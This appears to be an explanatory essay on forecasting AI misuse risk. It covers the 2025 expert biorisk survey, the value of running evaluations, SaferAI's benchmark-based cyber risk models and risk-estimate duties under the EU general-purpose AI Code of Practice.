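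When an evaluation result is a number, the risk estimate depends on the forecaster's whole distribution. Suppose Forecaster A accepts the wet-lab survey's median risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3% for success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%. Interpolating linearly between these gives a risk of about 0.52% at her median success rate of 16%. If she instead averages the risk across her five bins, weighted by their probabilities and using 1.3% for the top bin, she gets about 0.63%. Results above 40% have a tenth of her probability but contribute a fifth of the risk, which planners would miss if they asked only for her best guess.

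### Which evaluation is worth running?

Planners can use the same numbers to decide whether a test is worth its cost. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and safeguards that cost $5 billion a year would remove two-thirds of the risk. The table gives the expected annual cost of each choice for the expert whose overall risk estimate is 0.54%.

| | Risk | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards |
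|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.54% | $5.4 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Test, high score (20% likely) | 1.5% | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Test, low score (80% likely) | 0.3% | $3 billion | $6 billion |

Without the test, the cheaper choice is to go without safeguards, at $5.4 billion. With the test, the planners would adopt safeguards only after a high score, and the expected cost would be 0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $3 billion = $4.4 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $1 billion to them. (The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million.)

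A test is valuable when some plausible result would change what people do. Suppose another test has two equally likely results, which would put her risk at 0.60% or 0.48%. Safeguards would cost more than they save after either result, so the test is worth nothing for this decision, even though she is more uncertain about its result than about the first test's.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

The best-known conditional forecasts about AI evaluations come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a given capability by early 2026.

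| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies against jailbreaking and a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. In the experts' forecasts, these safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase from the influenza scenario. The experts gave the 0.4% figure for the influenza scenario, not for the virology test, although it appears soon after the 1.5% in the survey's summary.

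Most experts thought models would reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5% already. In the survey, 0.3% was the overall risk, whereas in the example above it was the risk after a low score. A respondent who gave both median answers could therefore have considered the virology result at most 20% likely (0.3% ÷ 1.5%). If she thought the risk without that result was 0.25%, she must have given the result only a 4% chance. Her 1.5% was for a situation she thought unlikely, in which AI was probably advancing faster in other ways too. It includes everything she would infer from the result, so the increase from 0.3%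 isn't an estimate of how much the capability itself would add to the risk.

An early result can also change what experts think of the test. Experts who learn that o3 has matched the virologists may conclude that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or that the test is a poorer guide to danger. Later answers fit the second reaction better. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel some months after the o3 result, the median estimate of annual risk was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once respondents had seen the wet-lab trial. Their survey defined an outbreak slightly differently, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Still, few of them can have concluded that the risk was now 1.5% because the condition had been met.

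The conditional answers are also a little odd. The median risk was slightly lower if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza than if it scored highly on a written test, although the first outcome seems more alarming. This may be due to chance in who answered. But Parry and colleagues' panel similarly expected the risk only to double if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold uplift, while the earlier panel's estimate for the virology test was five times its baseline. Experts may have given the test too much weight because it was the evaluation in the news.

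Nobody can settle this by waiting for outcomes. Even if the annual risk were 1.5%, there would be a 50% chance of going 46 years without such an epidemic. Researchers could check only the forecast of when AI would match the virologists, and it was off by at least five years. That error doesn't show that the risk estimates were also wrong, but those estimates have no track record.

### Risk models built on benchmark tasks

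The biorisk survey went from a capability to an epidemic in one step. The research organisation SaferAI splits the path into many smaller steps. In the method that Murray and colleagues describe, the expected annual damage from one kind of cyberattack is the product of four factors, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
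| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$25 million** | **$86 million** | **3.5** |

The damage more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than 60%. The analysts split the chance of success further by stage of attack, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. They estimate the values without AI from past incidents and have a specialist review them. To test this review, they once secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three.

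The values with AI come from experts, in these steps:

1. The analysts choose a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty.
2. They pick about five tasks, from easy to hard, as indicators of what a model can do.
3. For each task, they ask experts to imagine a model that nearly always solves it and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. How likely would a criminal group be to develop a certain kind of malware with that model's help?
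4. Each expert answers with the four numbers that the IDEA protocol asks for.
5. The analysts fit a curve to each answer, using a beta curve for probabilities and a related curve with adjustable limits for quantities.
6. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from her curves and works out the damage. It repeats this many times.

The last step, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a pooled distribution of the damage. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves her general outlook, so if she is pessimistic about everything, some of the simulated totals will rightly be very high.

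A risk estimate includes a forecast of a benchmark result when the model doesn't exist yet. Suppose experts give the criminal group a 30% chance of success if the third task is the hardest the model can solve, and a 45% chance if the fourth is the hardest. If a forecaster considers those outcomes 40% and 60% likely, the group's overall chance of success is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 45% = 39%.

Planners should draw the benchmark result once per simulation and use it for every factor, because a stronger model raises all of them together. For example, suppose a weak model would leave all four factors unchanged, a strong one would double each, and both are equally likely. The damage would then be either unchanged or 16 times as high, for an average of 8.5 times. If planners averaged each factor first, they would multiply four factors of 1.5 together and get only about 5.1 times.

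### What the human panel found hard

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench as indicators. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of these attacks in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Simulated panels made estimates at scale, and a human expert looked for implausible values.

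The experts varied widely in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because probabilities have an upper limit. An expert who thinks AI will greatly help attackers can raise a 50% chance of success to at most 100%, but she can multiply the number of attackers by ten. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the experts agreed least about the most capable models, which matter most for safety.

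The work is also slow. A risk model often has tens of factors, and most need estimates for about five levels of ability. With 20 factors, four numbers per estimate and two rounds, each expert would provide 800 numbers. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because AI risk modelling is so new and their method has limitations. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The best reported Cybench score had reached 82% by the end of 2025, and once models can solve every task, the experts' answers can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

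### Does it help to break a judgment into parts?

One reason to break a risk judgment into parts is that experts can answer narrow questions from what they know. Many more people can say whether a certain tool would help a criminal get past a company's login page than can say how much damage AI will add to cybercrime next year. Breaking up the judgment also makes clear where experts disagree and which stage of an attack is the bottleneck, which helps people choose defences and further tests.

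The objection is that errors in the parts compound. If an expert overestimates each of four factors by just 20%, the total will be twice what it should be. Safety arguments have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of an argument that an AI system can't help with cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and all of them had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needed about 99.3%. If each part had 95%, the conclusion would have only 70%. (This assumes that the parts are independent. Barrett and colleagues note that the requirement might ease if several separate arguments supported the same claim.)

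How badly errors compound depends on whether they are related. Suppose an expert's 90% range for each of the four factors runs from half her best guess to twice it. If her errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the 90% range for the product will run from a quarter of her central estimate to four times it. If they all have the same cause, such as overrating AI in general, the range will run from a sixteenth to 16 times. So if she could estimate the product directly to within a factor of ten, breaking it into factors would make her estimate more precise in the first case and less precise in the second.

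Errors in the factors are likely to be related, because all the estimates depend on the same benchmark results. Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators fail to draw out a model's full capability, every estimate will be too low. The factors also influence each other. If more attacks succeed, more criminals will probably try, but SaferAI's models don't yet include this link. Companies that lose a lot of money will also improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for both effects, but nobody else can see whether she did.

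SaferAI's experts estimate each stage's chance of success assuming the earlier stages succeeded, so the estimates can correctly be multiplied together. Multiplying separate success rates as if they were unrelated would have given a badly wrong result in the wet-lab trial.

Murray and colleagues warn that if a question is split too finely, experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out an attack, so their combined answers may not describe any real attack. They therefore don't split a stage when there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. If experts agree about every factor but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors fit together. Asking only the narrow questions can hide this disagreement, because the analysts have already decided how to combine the factors.

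The most sensible approach is probably to ask the expert for both the individual factors and a direct estimate of the damage, then compare the results, as in the check at the start of this section. If the factors imply $86 million of damage and her direct estimate is $40 million, she can look for a factor that seems too high or explain what the model leaves out. Without observed outcomes, though, we can't tell which estimate is more accurate. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions from their models before trials that measure how much AI helps people with cyberattacks. Comparing those predictions with the trial results would test at least parts of the models within months.

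### Forecasting duties in the EU code of practice

Developers of the most advanced models have a legal reason to make such forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that their current model has not reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

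These estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions. They can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers, and signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. For the four risks the code always covers (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation), signatories can't avoid making these estimates by choosing a measure other than tiers.

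If a developer forecasts "2028 to 2030" without giving a probability, readers can't tell whether it is a 50% range or a 95% range, so they can't score the forecast, and it is little help in deciding when to act. Suppose safeguards take nine months to build, and the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that a model reaches the next tier before they are ready. If the developer's forecast gives a 10% chance by June 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2029, work has to start by September 2027. Planning from the median would delay the start by a year.

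The choice of date matters under the code, because signatories must take measures before proceeding if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. The virology forecast that was off by at least five years is one argument for a wide margin.

The requirements for estimating harm are looser. Signatories must estimate its probability and severity, but they can use a distribution, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate". A developer could therefore comply without producing any numbers for the formula at the start of this section. No one could compare "moderate" with a numerical limit like the one in American aviation, where the most serious failures must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The code requires state-of-the-art methods, but according to Jackson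 and colleagues, experts haven't agreed on what those are. They add that California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit also leave the methods largely open.

How easily a timeline can be checked depends on how the developer defines its tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a section for these timelines. Its cyberattack tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. This is nearly a resolution rule, but it would still need a named set of challenges and a harness. The tier for chemical and biological weapons is harder to forecast. A model reaches it by matching certain earlier models on benchmarks, unless later evidence, such as a wet-lab trial, indicates otherwise. A forecaster would have to predict the scores, whether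 anyone will run such a trial, and how the developer would interpret it.

Differences in definitions also complicate plans to combine companies' forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. If one company's tier begins at eight-hour challenges and another's at two-hour challenges, averaging their forecast dates would be meaningless. The companies would first have to agree on a common threshold and then each give probabilities for the same dates.

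Developers also have a stake in these forecasts, because a later date lets them postpone expensive safeguards. The EU's AI Office is well placed to detect a pattern of dates that are too late, since signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks and every update, and must reassess the frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. If the estimates were distributions, the office could score each one as its dates passed. Anyone reading a developer's published timeline can more simply check whether it names a measurable threshold and gives a probability for at least one date.
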